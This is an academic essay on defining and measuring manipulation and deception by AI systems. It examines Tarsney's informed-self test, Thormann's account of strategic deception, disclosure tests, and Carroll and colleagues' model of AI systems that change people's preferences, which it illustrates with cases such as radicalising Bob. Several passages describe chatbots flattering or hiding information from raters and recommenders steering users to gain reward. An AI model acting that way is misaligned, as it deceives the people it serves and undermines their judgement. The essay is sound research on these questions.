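Like the ideal-adviser theorists, Tarsney has the informed self judge what is appropriate for the actual person. In an earlier version of his paper, the standard was what the informed person would do. He dropped it because, as Lonnie-Plus illustrates, someone who already has the information has no use for more. By that standard, a chatbot that told the actual Mara to visit the community before deciding would be leading her astray, because the informed Mara would not need to visit. As an adviser, the informed Mara can recommend the visit.

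The adviser is harder to apply to beliefs. The informed Mara may think that 0.3 was a sensible estimate for someone who had read nothing. If she endorsed it for that reason, a chatbot that told the actual Mara the truth would move her away from the endorsed belief. So the standard can't be whether what the person knew justified the belief. The numerical example avoids this problem by assuming that the informed Mara endorses her own estimate.

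Tarsney's adviser is harder for Mara to dismiss than a perfectly rational stranger, because she can become that adviser by reading the file and thinking about it. She may also have asked for the file.

### A bad method and a good choice

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and says "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Suppose the shame leads the user to eat fewer takeaways, and the user would endorse this change with full information and time to think. On Tarsney's definition, the assistant hasn't manipulated the user. It hasn't obviously deceived them either, because they can feel ashamed without acquiring a false belief.

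Tarsney accepts results of this kind. He contrasts his definition with the one in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which counts bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them as manipulation if the AI benefits. Tarsney objects that bypassing deliberation can be harmless. If an AI is very trustworthy, people may take its word, and it may use their intuitions to lead them to wise choices. He thinks what matters is whether they arrive at beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

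His examples show that people don't always need to deliberate, but they don't show that the method never matters. An adviser's reliability is a good reason to take their word, but the shamed user has learned nothing about the meal. In that respect, the assistant is like the teacher who tricked a student into a valuable class.

Many researchers define manipulation by its method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as influence that compromises people's reasoning. Klenk's standard is indifference to reasons, so the assistant is manipulative if it shames users only because shame works. This standard also applies to automated systems, such as a program that recommends whatever holds people's attention, even if nobody behind it ever intended to trick them.

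But an assessor may find the method harder to identify than the effect. Klenk points out that the same words, "you promised to give it to me!", can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. And a company that shamed all its users would probably fail Tarsney's test with many of them, since some had thought about the meal and wanted it. A bad method passes his test most easily when the speaker knows the recipient well enough to use it only where the result will be welcome.

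### Honest mistakes

The opposite problem arises when a well-meaning speaker gets something wrong. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress by Thormann, describes a woman called Mary whose phone shows the wrong date. On a Monday, she tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He teases her for getting the day wrong, but believes her when she shows him the phone. Mary has made a mistake, but her statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition because it moved John away from what he would believe if he had seen the correct date.

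Language models make similar mistakes. In Thormann's second example, several people on internet forums have claimed that a seahorse emoji exists. A model trained on these discussions represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as its source. The user forms a false belief that checking the available information would have corrected, so this statement is deceptive too.

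Requiring that deception benefit the deceiver would not rule out Mary's case, because she benefited from John's false belief when he stopped laughing at her. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, includes this requirement, defining a system as deceptive if its signals produce false beliefs and actions that benefit the system. Thormann uses Mary's case against another definition of this type.

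Thormann has further objections to definitions that leave out the speaker's internal states. Researchers who study strategic deception usually exclude hallucinations, which are incidental falsehoods, and trained reflexes. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without needing any idea of what they believe, and a model may flatter users only because flattery was rated highly in training. Tarsney's definition can cover hallucinations and flattery as well as cunning lies. A cunning system is more dangerous because it can adapt what it says to each listener's beliefs. Its behaviour may also look exactly like honesty, in which case researchers have to look inside the model for signs of deception, and a definition based on effects doesn't specify what those signs are.

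Thormann proposes that a system deceives strategically when it causes someone to have a false belief, represents that belief as false, and behaves as it does because it aims for the person to have that belief and represents the behaviour as a way to produce it. "Represents" and "aims" refer to internal states that guide behaviour the way beliefs and desires do. Thormann defines these states so broadly that even a thermostat has them in a very limited form, which avoids most of the dispute about whether AI has a mind. Under this definition, neither Mary nor the seahorse model deceives strategically.

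The disagreement is partly about purpose. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, not strategic deception. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot hallucinated it needs protection regardless of what the chatbot represented. Recent evaluations of AI systems differ on whether deception requires intent. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tells its graders not to count ordinary factual or reasoning errors unless there is evidence of an attempt to mislead. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, sets intent aside because the auditors have only the transcript and a set of reference materials. They count a claim as deceptive if it is unreliable when checked against those references and the error is material. This is closer to the objective standard that Tarsney rejected, since it does not consider the person's own informed view.

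Robert Noggle, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, has a different reason for not judging influence by the recipient's standards. People who try to influence someone often don't know what that person considers ideal, so they couldn't tell whether they were manipulating. Noggle concludes that manipulating someone means leading them away from what the manipulator considers ideal for them. The objection seems to apply to Tarsney as well, because even a scrupulous recruiter can't check what Mara would endorse after a month of reading. It is a serious objection if the purpose is to blame someone, but it matters less for a safety standard, because a car with faulty brakes is unsafe even if the manufacturer couldn't have known about them.

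Under Tarsney's definition, an honest mistake can be manipulative. Suppose the chatbot reports an out-of-date figure for how many members leave, and Mara joins because of it. If her informed self would have advised against joining, the statement was manipulative by this definition, but most people would say that she was unlucky to be given an old figure. It would be less surprising to call the mistake "misleading", the word Tarsney uses to cover both his definitions.

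Definitions that don't require intent can also be far too broad. Kenton and colleagues concede that theirs may include stories that play on the emotions and jokes that briefly plant a false belief. Tarsney's definition handles the joke better, because people's beliefs return to what they were after they laugh. But it assesses a statement relative to a question, and almost any statement will mislead somebody about something. An honest brochure with a photograph taken in June may leave Mara too optimistic about the weather. Requiring the error to be material, as *ASSERT* does, would exclude this case, but someone would then have to decide which errors matter to Mara.

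### The order in which she reads

Railton's idealised advisers might reach different conclusions if they learned things in a different order, but a philosopher can at least stipulate that they weigh everything correctly. Mara can still reason badly under semi-ideal conditions. If she reads the members' letters first, she may take the complaints of people who left as the grumbling any group produces, but if she reads the complaints first, she may take the letters as evidence of pressure to sound happy.

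Suppose one order would take her to 0.6 on whether most members stay, as before, and the other would take her to 0.35. If the standard is 0.6, the description that moved her from 0.3 to 0.5 is acceptable because it brought her closer. If the standard is 0.35, the same description is deceptive because she started 0.05 away and is now 0.15 away. The statements that took her to 0.2 and to 0.95 fail by either standard.

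An assessor could therefore trust only the verdicts that stay the same in every reasonable order. That would leave many mild influences undecided, which may be the right result. Researchers could estimate how much verdicts vary by giving many people the same file in random orders, but each reader, like Mara, can read it for the first time only once. Choosing the order for Mara also influences her, and a recruiter allowed to choose it would know where to put the letters to get a favorable verdict.

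### When her values have already changed

Reading can correct false beliefs that Mara got from lies. If she is devoted to the community because of a clinic that doesn't exist, checking the register may end her devotion. But suppose six months of talks have made her care less about her patients and more about belonging somewhere. No record can contradict what she cares about. In July she could spend a month with the file, understand all of it, and endorse staying, even though she would have endorsed medicine if she had read the same file in January.

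Suppose that in August the chatbot urges Mara not to go home for Christmas, and she doesn't go. By this test, the advice wasn't manipulative if her informed August self approves of it, but it was if the assessor uses her January self instead. Mara is the recipient in both months, so asking what she would endorse doesn't determine which month's values to use. An assessor who judges each message by the values Mara held when she received it will have the same trouble as Harms with his one-minute pauses, since a campaign that changes her values slowly may pass at every step.

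Tarsney's terms do allow an assessor to avoid this problem. He defines a "statement" as linguistic output of any length, so the assessor can treat the six months of talks as a single statement to the Mara of January and judge the whole campaign by her old values. A change of mind needn't count as manipulation under this test, because the informed January Mara would also see the published arguments for religious life. If reading those arguments would persuade her, the chatbot may have only introduced them, but if they persuade her only after half a year of nightly conversation, something besides the arguments probably influenced her.

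That other factor might be innocent, since religious life may be a transformative experience in Paul's sense. Semi-ideal conditions include members' written accounts of the experience but not the experience itself, so the standard is biased against values that people can acquire only through experience.

### Telling her about the influence itself

The public record is mainly about the community and probably won't contain the recruiter's reasons for what he did, which are often what people most want to know when they suspect manipulation. *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) proposes a test based on such reasons, with two conditions that an influence must meet to be free of manipulation.

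The first condition, "suitable reasons", requires the influencer to give only reasons that they also regard as supporting the conclusion. The reasons needn't be good or decisive. A teetotaller can honestly recommend a small brewery's beer over a big company's on moral grounds, even though they will drink neither. The second, "testimonial honesty", requires the influencer to intend to provide relevant and truthful information, and not to hide anything pertinent about their own intentions. Someone who sells junk food as nutritious can meet the first condition, because good nutrition would be a reason to buy it, and still violate the second.

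The British tax office once added a true sentence to its letters to people who owed tax, telling them that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. Payments rose by 4.5%. On Dowding and Oprea's account, however effective the letter was, it wasn't manipulative if the officials thought other people's punctuality was a reason to pay and chose the information because it was relevant.

Both conditions concern what the influencer thinks, so the results differ from Tarsney's in exactly the cases that gave him trouble. Mary believed her phone and meant to inform John, so by these conditions she did not manipulate him. The health assistant's designers would have to say whether they think shame is a reason to skip a meal.

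Many influences don't come with reasons. When a supermarket puts a product at eye level, more people buy it, though nobody has given them a reason to. Dowding and Oprea count such influence as manipulative to some degree unless someone explains it, as the government of Singapore does when it writes to residents about its organ donor scheme. They use a "hypothetical disclosure test" to find out how manipulative an unexplained influence is. The assessor writes down what the influencer would say if they meant to be relevant and truthful. A cafeteria might say that it puts the salad at eye level because people are more likely to choose it there, and it wants them to eat healthily. A supermarket might have to say that the product is there because its maker paid the most.

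The degree of manipulation is the distance between the reasons in this statement and reasons that the influencer finds acceptable. Dowding and Oprea say that "distance" is a metaphor. As a psychological shortcut, they suggest considering how embarrassed the influencer would be to make the statement in public. The assessor can also consider how the target would react. They surmise that people who agree with the reasons wouldn't feel manipulated and people who disagree would.

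A human recruiter's statement might be, "Whenever you mentioned your patients I ignored you for a week, because I had noticed that you then stopped mentioning them." Most people would find this very hard to say. The test therefore detects the silences even if Mara's informed self endorses the life they led her to, which Tarsney's definition can't do. The test also isn't limited to statements.

Tarsney suggests that AI-generated content should carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt and the full original output, which would make part of this hypothetical disclosure real. If someone had instructed the chatbot to turn cold at any mention of hospitals, Mara could read the instruction. Often, though, no such instruction would exist. Klenk describes software that tries out several versions of a website and automatically adopts whichever sells the most. The adopted version may be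 manipulative even though nobody chose it for that reason or even looked at it. An honest owner would disclose that they used what worked and didn't ask why. That would be informative, but perhaps someone in sales wouldn't find it very embarrassing to admit.

Embarrassment depends on the influencer's conscience as much as on the influence. Werner makes a similar objection to Noggle's account with the character Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in an ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so on that account he can't be a manipulator, whatever he does to them. He wouldn't be embarrassed by disclosure either. A recruiter who regards silence as a spiritual discipline might be somewhat proud to describe what he did to Mara.

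The target's reaction doesn't reliably correct for this. In January, Mara would have been appalled by the statement about her patients. By July, she may agree with the recruiter that thinking about them was holding her back, and thank him for his patience. The silences would still count as manipulative because he gave her no reasons at the time, but by both measures of degree they would be barely manipulative.

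## One case of influence judged by several versions of the same person

A numerical example makes it easier to see how much the verdict on an influence depends on which version of the person gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change the preferences people use to judge them. The paper expresses each version's opinion of the AI as a score, so we can calculate what the AI should do if only certain versions count.

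### The parts of the model

The model separates a person's outside situation from their state of mind. The state of mind includes beliefs, moods and preferences, because any of these can affect how someone rates an AI. At each step the AI takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next situation and state of mind. Each state of mind has its own scores for what the AI does.

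*S* is the set of situations, Θ the set of states of mind and *A* the set of actions. At step *t* the person is in situation *s*ₜ and state of mind θₜ, and the AI takes action *a*ₜ. The transition rule *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the probability of the next situation and state of mind. *R*(θ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the score that the person would give the step when in state of mind θ. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in AI, has only one set of scores, so there is no need to choose whose to use.

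The θ in the score can differ from the person's state of mind at that step. Someone sober can have firm views about how friends should treat them when they are drunk, and the model includes such views, so any version of a person can judge any part of that person's history.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob initially dismisses conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as his original self or returns him to it. Original Bob scores each step at −100 if the AI shows him the material and +10 if it does nothing. Influenced Bob scores the same actions at +100 and −100. Original Bob wants the AI never to show him the material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it to keep showing him the material even if he stops believing.

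Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories three times in a row:

| Step | Which Bob is present when the AI acts | Original Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score | Score from the Bob who is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | Influenced | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| 3 | Influenced | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| Total | | −300 | +300 | +100 |

If the AI does nothing for three steps, Bob stays as he was. Original Bob gives this a total score of +30. He is present at every step, so adding up the scores from whichever Bob is present also gives +30. Influenced Bob never exists, but he would have given it −300.

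No course of action gets the highest score from both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which scores to add up before the AI can act.

#### The self who is present

If each self judges the moments it lives through, which may seem fairest, the AI maximises the sum of *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) over *H* steps. Under this objective, it should show Bob conspiracy theories at every step, because +100 is more than +30. The original Bob's objection counts only at the first step, because all later scores come from a Bob who loves the material.

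The result depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over two steps, constant influence scores a total of 0 and inaction scores 20, so the AI should leave Bob alone. Over three steps, influence becomes worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the influenced self's long-run average score can exceed the best average available to the original self, an AI that plans far enough ahead should bring about the influenced self.

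Original Bob could not settle the matter by objecting more strongly, as a defender of this rule might suggest, because influenced Bob could raise his own score too. If original Bob had scored the first showing at −171, constant influence over three steps would total 29, and the AI would leave him alone. But influenced Bob could then raise his score from 100 to 101, which would bring the total to 31. Neither has any reason to stop, so the scores measure how hard each is bargaining rather than how much he minds being influenced.

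The rule can even lead an AI to do what every self opposes. In another of the paper's examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction totals 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gains by producing a self who gives both options higher scores. As with Pettigrew's weighted averages, scores from two selves may not be on the same scale, and an AI that can choose which self will be present can exploit this.

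According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time resemble this rule, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

#### The final self

If the final self judges everything, the AI maximises the sum of *R*(θ_H; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where θ_H is the state of mind after the last step. Original Bob's objection no longer counts, and constant influence scores +300 over three steps, against +30 for inaction. Influence scores higher even over a single step, with +100 against +10.

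Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people rate a response after reading it. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions about how raters' states of mind affect training, but it would help explain why chatbots flatter their raters or hide information from them.

#### The initial self

If the original Bob is the judge, the AI adds up *R*(θ₀; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where θ₀ is his initial state of mind. Influencing him scores −300 and doing nothing scores +30, so the AI should not influence him.

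This answer depends on when the AI arrives, even though it looks right here. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, then by the same test the AI should keep him one. If he later recovered by chance, the AI should turn him back, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because he will say he wants more of the same as long as the AI keeps him influenced.

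#### The self Bob would have become

Judging by Bob's initial self ignores any way he might have changed without the AI. An alternative is to judge each step by the self he would have been at that point if the AI had done nothing. In this case Bob would have stayed as he was, so the AI should again leave him alone.

A small change to the story can remove this protection. Suppose that, even without the AI, Bob had a probability *p* of being a conspiracy theorist by a given step. The rule weights the two Bobs' scores by *p* and 1 − *p*, so influence scores 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100, and inaction scores −100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 110*p*. Once *p* is above about 0.35, the AI should show him conspiracy theories under this rule. For example, a second manipulator with a 40% chance of success would be enough to justify manipulation by the AI. Bob would probably have stayed sceptical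 without the AI, but the influenced Bob's stronger feelings outweigh this.

A stricter version forbids the AI from influencing how Bob's preferences change at all, but lets it satisfy whatever preferences he has at the time. This protects Bob, but an AI tutor or therapist under the same restriction could do little of what people want from it.

#### A self chosen in advance

One could instead give a single self permanent authority, but that choice would determine the result. If original Bob is the judge, the AI should do nothing, and if influenced Bob is the judge, it should never stop influencing him. As an example of a privileged self, Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve the wishes people would have if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Perhaps no AI could turn the actual Bob into such a person. Someone would then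 have to estimate the scores this idealized Bob would give without being able to observe him, and the dispute over which self should judge would become a dispute over those estimates.

### The reluctant poet

A second example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, shows that the initial self can be an unsafe judge even when nobody has influenced it yet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. But once he is living as a poet, he can't stand it, and he scores each further step at −10.

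If only the initial Derek's scores count, the AI should make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. Even an AI that serves only a person's initial wishes can therefore have reason to change the person. Derek wishes for a life that will change him, and fulfilling that wish turns him into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later Derek's misery could be arbitrarily deep without affecting the calculation.

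Asking who Derek would have become without the AI gives the same answer, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry. Asking his final self gives a stranger answer, that the AI should encourage Derek at every step except the last. The point of stopping there is apparently to bring back the ambitious Derek, who can look back with satisfaction on years of poetry that another version of him had to endure.

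The rules compare as follows when both men start out as their original selves and the AI has at least three steps:

| Whose scores count | What the AI should do to Bob | What the AI should do to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The self present at each step | Influence him | Leave him alone |
| The final self | Influence him | Make him a poet until the last step |
| The initial self | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
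| The self he would have become | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| The present self, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| The present self, if the AI may not alter the course of his preferences | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Looking only one step ahead removes the reward for creating an easily pleased Bob. It also misses later harms, such as Derek's unhappiness, or a reader's loss of trust in a site after enjoying one of its misleading headlines.

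Carroll and colleagues think the AI should leave both men alone, though they say readers may disagree. Derek's case is more debatable. He knows that poetry may not make him happy and wants it anyway, and an honest friend who encouraged him wouldn't obviously be manipulating him. The example shows more clearly that an influence can be bad for someone who endorses it than that such an influence can be manipulative. A test that relies on the original self's approval should therefore not also be used to judge whether the person is better off.

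### Requiring every self to agree

Since each choice of judge goes wrong somewhere, Carroll and colleagues propose a condition that doesn't choose. An AI's conduct is "unambiguously desirable" if every self it could bring about likes that conduct at least as much as inaction. Write *EU*(θ, π) for the total score that self θ would expect to give to a policy π, which is a rule for how the AI acts. The condition is then

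*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, π₀) for every θ in Θ,

where π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing.

For Bob, only inaction meets the condition. Every showing leaves original Bob 110 points worse off than being left alone, and no amount of enthusiasm from influenced Bob can make up for it. Because one self's gain can't offset another's loss, the selves' scores don't need to be on the same scale, and a self can't win by exaggerating.

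The condition sometimes permits influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk them into either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think staying stuck is the worst outcome. Either push is therefore unambiguously desirable. Inaction also meets the condition, so Carroll and colleagues add a requirement of Pareto efficiency, which rules out a policy if another permitted one is better for at least one self and worse for none. This excludes leaving Taylor stuck, but it doesn't decide between cooking and teaching.

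Agreement like this is rare when people's values differ much, and in many settings the AI is not permitted to do anything. Agreement is especially hard for a powerful AI to get, because Θ contains every state of mind it could produce, including those it does not intend to produce. Each new way of changing a person therefore adds potential vetoes over things the AI could already do. Suppose a tutor's only possible effect is to make a pupil like algebra. It needs approval from the pupil as they are now and from the version who likes algebra. If it could also make the pupil despise all schooling, that version would have to approve the algebra lessons too.

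Inaction, by contrast, always meets the condition, because the condition compares it only with itself. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the condition allows the AI to let him drift back to his original self, however much he objects. This seems fine in Bob's case, but it favors inaction even though none of his selves agreed to that.

Requiring unanimity would make a test for manipulation produce many false alarms. If Mara had dreaded religious life in January, an honest recruiter who changed her mind would fail the test. The test might also pass dishonest influence. If the AI got Taylor out of their paralysis by inventing a shortage of teachers, all three Taylors might still prefer this to staying stuck. The model could treat lying and honest advice as separate actions, and then a Taylor who hated being lied to could give the lie a low score. But Carroll and colleagues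 acknowledge that the selves in their model can express views about influence only indirectly, through scores like these. The selves can't directly score the change from one state of mind to another, which is what a preference-change preference is about.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

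These scores are the same as Bob's, and the two models match in every other way. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would be disturbed by an AI that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If they are right about both, no rule that uses only the scores and the way the selves change can give the right answer in both cases, because any such rule that forbids influencing Bob also forbids nudging Diana.

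One could deny that the cases differ. Perhaps Diana has every right to an evening on the couch and the trainer should respect it, and Carroll and colleagues take this worry about paternalism seriously. But the same numbers also fit other stories. Suppose the conspiracy is real and the AI shows Bob genuine documents. He doesn't want to see them, but afterward he is glad he did and wants more. That would be education, even if unwelcome, and his verdicts before and after would be the same as if the AI had shown him fabrications.

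Another reply is that the model is incomplete, and that Bob's and Diana's scores would differ if they reflected everything that matters. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information, especially as scores. Accepting this reply also means accepting that the scores alone can't identify manipulation. To distinguish the documents from the inventions, an assessor has to add a fact about what the AI did, such as whether the material was true.

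### Constructive Alignment

A more recent proposal, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), builds on the same model and adds some of the missing facts. It separates the person's beliefs from their preferences and arranges the preferences in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Kanwal and Tran consider unambiguous desirability too conservative because it would often recommend inaction. They think AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how the systems shape them. In their proposal, the AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints.

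One constraint is called reflective endorsement, and Kanwal and Tran measure it from the final self. If τ is the whole history and θ_T the person's preferences at its end, the constraint is

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures the final self's dissatisfaction with the history and ε is the amount that designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the final self would prefer some readily available revision of what happened.

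Three steps of influence satisfy this constraint, because influenced Bob gives them +300, the highest total available, and would revise nothing. If the AI instead influences Bob twice and then lets him recover, original Bob makes the final judgement. He gives the history −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, when he could have had +30. The constraint may therefore rule out indoctrination that wears off but allow indoctrination that lasts, so once an AI has started to influence Bob, it can satisfy the constraint by making sure he never recovers. Later gladness is weak evidence even without a manipulator, and here the AI can produce it.

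So the other four constraints have to protect against manipulated approval. One of them, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences over time. It could catch a recommender that fills someone's evenings with videos they despise themselves for watching. But a thorough manipulator also changes the deeper layers, which removes the conflict. Beth would show none, because her new values agree perfectly. And someone with honest doubts about their career might show a great deal of conflict without having been manipulated.

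Epistemic integrity requires that influence not be expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences. This constraint separates the genuine documents from the invented ones, which the scores alone couldn't do, and it would stop a recruiter from inventing a clinic. It covers only factual error, so it doesn't apply to shame, or to a week of silence that leaves Mara's beliefs about the world as accurate as before.

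Most of the protection against manipulation here comes from bounded influence, which limits how far a person's expected preferences may move from a baseline, both at any one time and in total. Let original Bob's preferences be 0 and influenced Bob's be 1, with inaction as the baseline. Three steps of influence put him at a distance of 1 after each step, for a total of 3. A total limit of 2 would forbid this whatever he thought of it afterwards, and so would a limit of one half at any one time. A manipulator can't evade these limits by going slowly, as with Harms's one-minute pauses, because the baseline doesn't move with Bob.

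The formula has a gap, though, because it compares averages. Suppose political attitudes run from −1 to +1 and Bob would have stayed at 0. If an AI tosses a coin to decide which side to make him an extremist of, his expected attitude is still 0, so the AI uses none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this because it compares the full range of outcomes and their probabilities.

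A limit on the size of a change also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The budget that protects Bob stops the trainer from getting Diana off the couch for three steps. Kanwal and Tran would let designers vary the baseline, for example by comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. By this measure, the AI has changed nothing if a human trainer would also have got Diana moving. But the AI that shows Bob conspiracy theories has also changed nothing if his baseline is an ordinary video site that would have shown him the same ones. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence. They leave open both the choice of baseline and the size of the budget.

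The remaining constraint, empowerment, requires the AI to keep a person's options open when the AI is uncertain what they want, or when their preferences are unstable or in conflict. For Mara, this might mean helping her take a year's leave from the hospital before she resigns. This would protect her in the spring, while she is wavering. By July she is sure of what she wants, and an AI that considered only her present certainty would see little reason to preserve her option to return. To apply the constraint then, the AI would have to treat the change it had caused as a sign that her preferences are unstable, which the proposal permits but doesn't state explicitly.

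Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. But they chose the constraints on everyone's behalf, as they openly say, so these are not a person's own preferences about how their preferences change. If Mara still had her rule about silence, a designer would have to add it as a sixth constraint.

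## Whether the test can be carried out

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, we knew from the start how each possible Bob would score the AI. Nobody has such scores for Mara. An assessor would have to work out what verdict she would have given if she had never met the recruiter, and the obvious objection is that we can't know this.

### Four objections

The complaint that the test cannot be carried out mixes up four objections. Some count against the test as a definition of manipulation, and others only against its use as a procedure. The test could be correct as a definition even if it is hard to apply, but it is useless as a procedure if nobody can follow it.

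**The other self can't be observed.** Nobody can interview the Mara who never met the recruiter. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient without a pill either, and it still makes sense to say that the pill cured her. The problem therefore doesn't undermine the definition, but anyone applying the test has to rely on indirect evidence. It is less serious for Tarsney's standard, because someone can give the actual Mara the file and a month to read it.

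**There may be no fact about what the other Mara would say.** If she would object after a good spring on the ward but not mind after a bad one, then "the Mara who never met the recruiter" describes several people who disagree. Even one person's answers can be unstable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and their answers matched only 79.5% of the time. This objection counts against the definition, which gives no answer when there is no fact about what she would say. Using probabilities in the definition would limit the problem. If Mara would object in 95% of the ways her six months could plausibly have gone, the result is clear enough, though somebody still has to decide which ways are plausible.

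**Even an approximation requires too many resources.** This objection applies only to the procedure, but it is still awkward for Tarsney, because he chose modest conditions partly so that researchers could create them.

**Whoever runs the test can steer the result.** The assessor chooses the baseline, describes what the recruiter did and decides what goes in the file. A rigged test is a fault in the procedure, as it is in a drug trial, and similar precautions help, such as publishing the plan in advance and letting both sides choose material. But if every way of presenting the facts favours one side, there may be no neutral presentation for the definition to refer to. In that case the verdict is indeterminate, and the objection applies to the definition as well as the procedure.

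### What a randomised experiment can recover

Medical researchers get around the unobservable patient by giving the pill to a random half of a group. In principle, someone could study recruiters in the same way. Suppose there are four types of trainee doctor, equally common, and that each type would report the following interest in joining the community, from 0 to 10:

| Type of trainee | Interest without the talks | Interest with the talks | Effect of the talks |
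|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| B | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| C | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| D | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The researcher sees only one of the two scores for each trainee, because each trainee either has the talks or doesn't. If the groups are large, both average about 5, so the researcher correctly concludes that the average effect is zero. Yet the talks changed every trainee's score by at least four points. Comparing all the scores doesn't help, because both groups contain the same mixture of 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s, just as they would if the talks had affected nobody.

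The researcher could do better by measuring something relevant beforehand. If types A and C are lonely and the others aren't, the average effect is +5 among the lonely trainees and −5 among the rest. But these are still averages, just over smaller groups.

When the outcome is a yes or no, an experiment can put limits on how many people's choices were changed. Suppose that 80 of every 100 trainees join after the talks and 30 of every 100 join without them. At most 30 of the 80 would have joined anyway, so the talks made the difference for at least 50. They made the difference for at most 70, because only 70 would have stayed out without them. If Mara joined after the talks and we know nothing else about her, the experiment doesn't establish whether she would otherwise have stayed in medicine, but it puts the probability between 62.5% and 87.5%.

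In an experiment, the researcher could also get verdicts by describing the recruiter's methods to the trainees who never had the talks and asking whether they would accept being treated that way. These are real people whom the recruiter hasn't influenced. If 95 in 100 object to the silences, the unexposed Mara probably would too, unless she differs from them in some relevant way.

Researchers can sometimes observe the same person with and without an influence if it is small and reversible. For example, a cafeteria can move the salad to eye level every other week and record what each customer buys. Mara's meeting with the recruiter can't be undone, so researchers can't observe what she would have chosen without it. No ethics committee would let a researcher deceive a random half of a group for six months to see who gives up medicine, so experiments on influence mostly have to use milder methods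 and shorter conversations.

### Tarsney's three-way comparison

Tarsney describes how researchers could measure whether an AI system tends to mislead people. They would compare what people believe or choose before seeing the system's output, what they believe or choose afterward, and what they endorse in the closest approximation to semi-ideal conditions that the researchers can arrange. To assess a system as a whole, they would repeat this with many people and a wide range of questions. To test for misuse, they could prompt the system to deceive, or prompt it to persuade without warning it against deception. Evaluators could then publish a trustworthiness score for each system, and regulators could ban the worst.

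The researchers would have to decide whether the same people go through all three stages. If Mara reads the file after talking to the chatbot, her informed view may still show the chatbot's influence. Having other people read the file without talking to the chatbot avoids this problem, but the researchers can then compare only groups. Suppose two people start 50% confident of a claim. With full information, one would be 80% confident and the other 20%. The chatbot moves the first to 20% and the second to 80%. The average is 50% at all three stages, even though the chatbot has left each person 60 percentage points away from their informed view.

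Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model would take at least "thousands of human work-hours". This is plausible, since 500 people each spending one eight-hour day on a file would take 4,000 hours. Companies can also make customised versions of a model cheaply, and a political campaign would probably use its own. Tarsney calls testing each version this carefully "completely infeasible".

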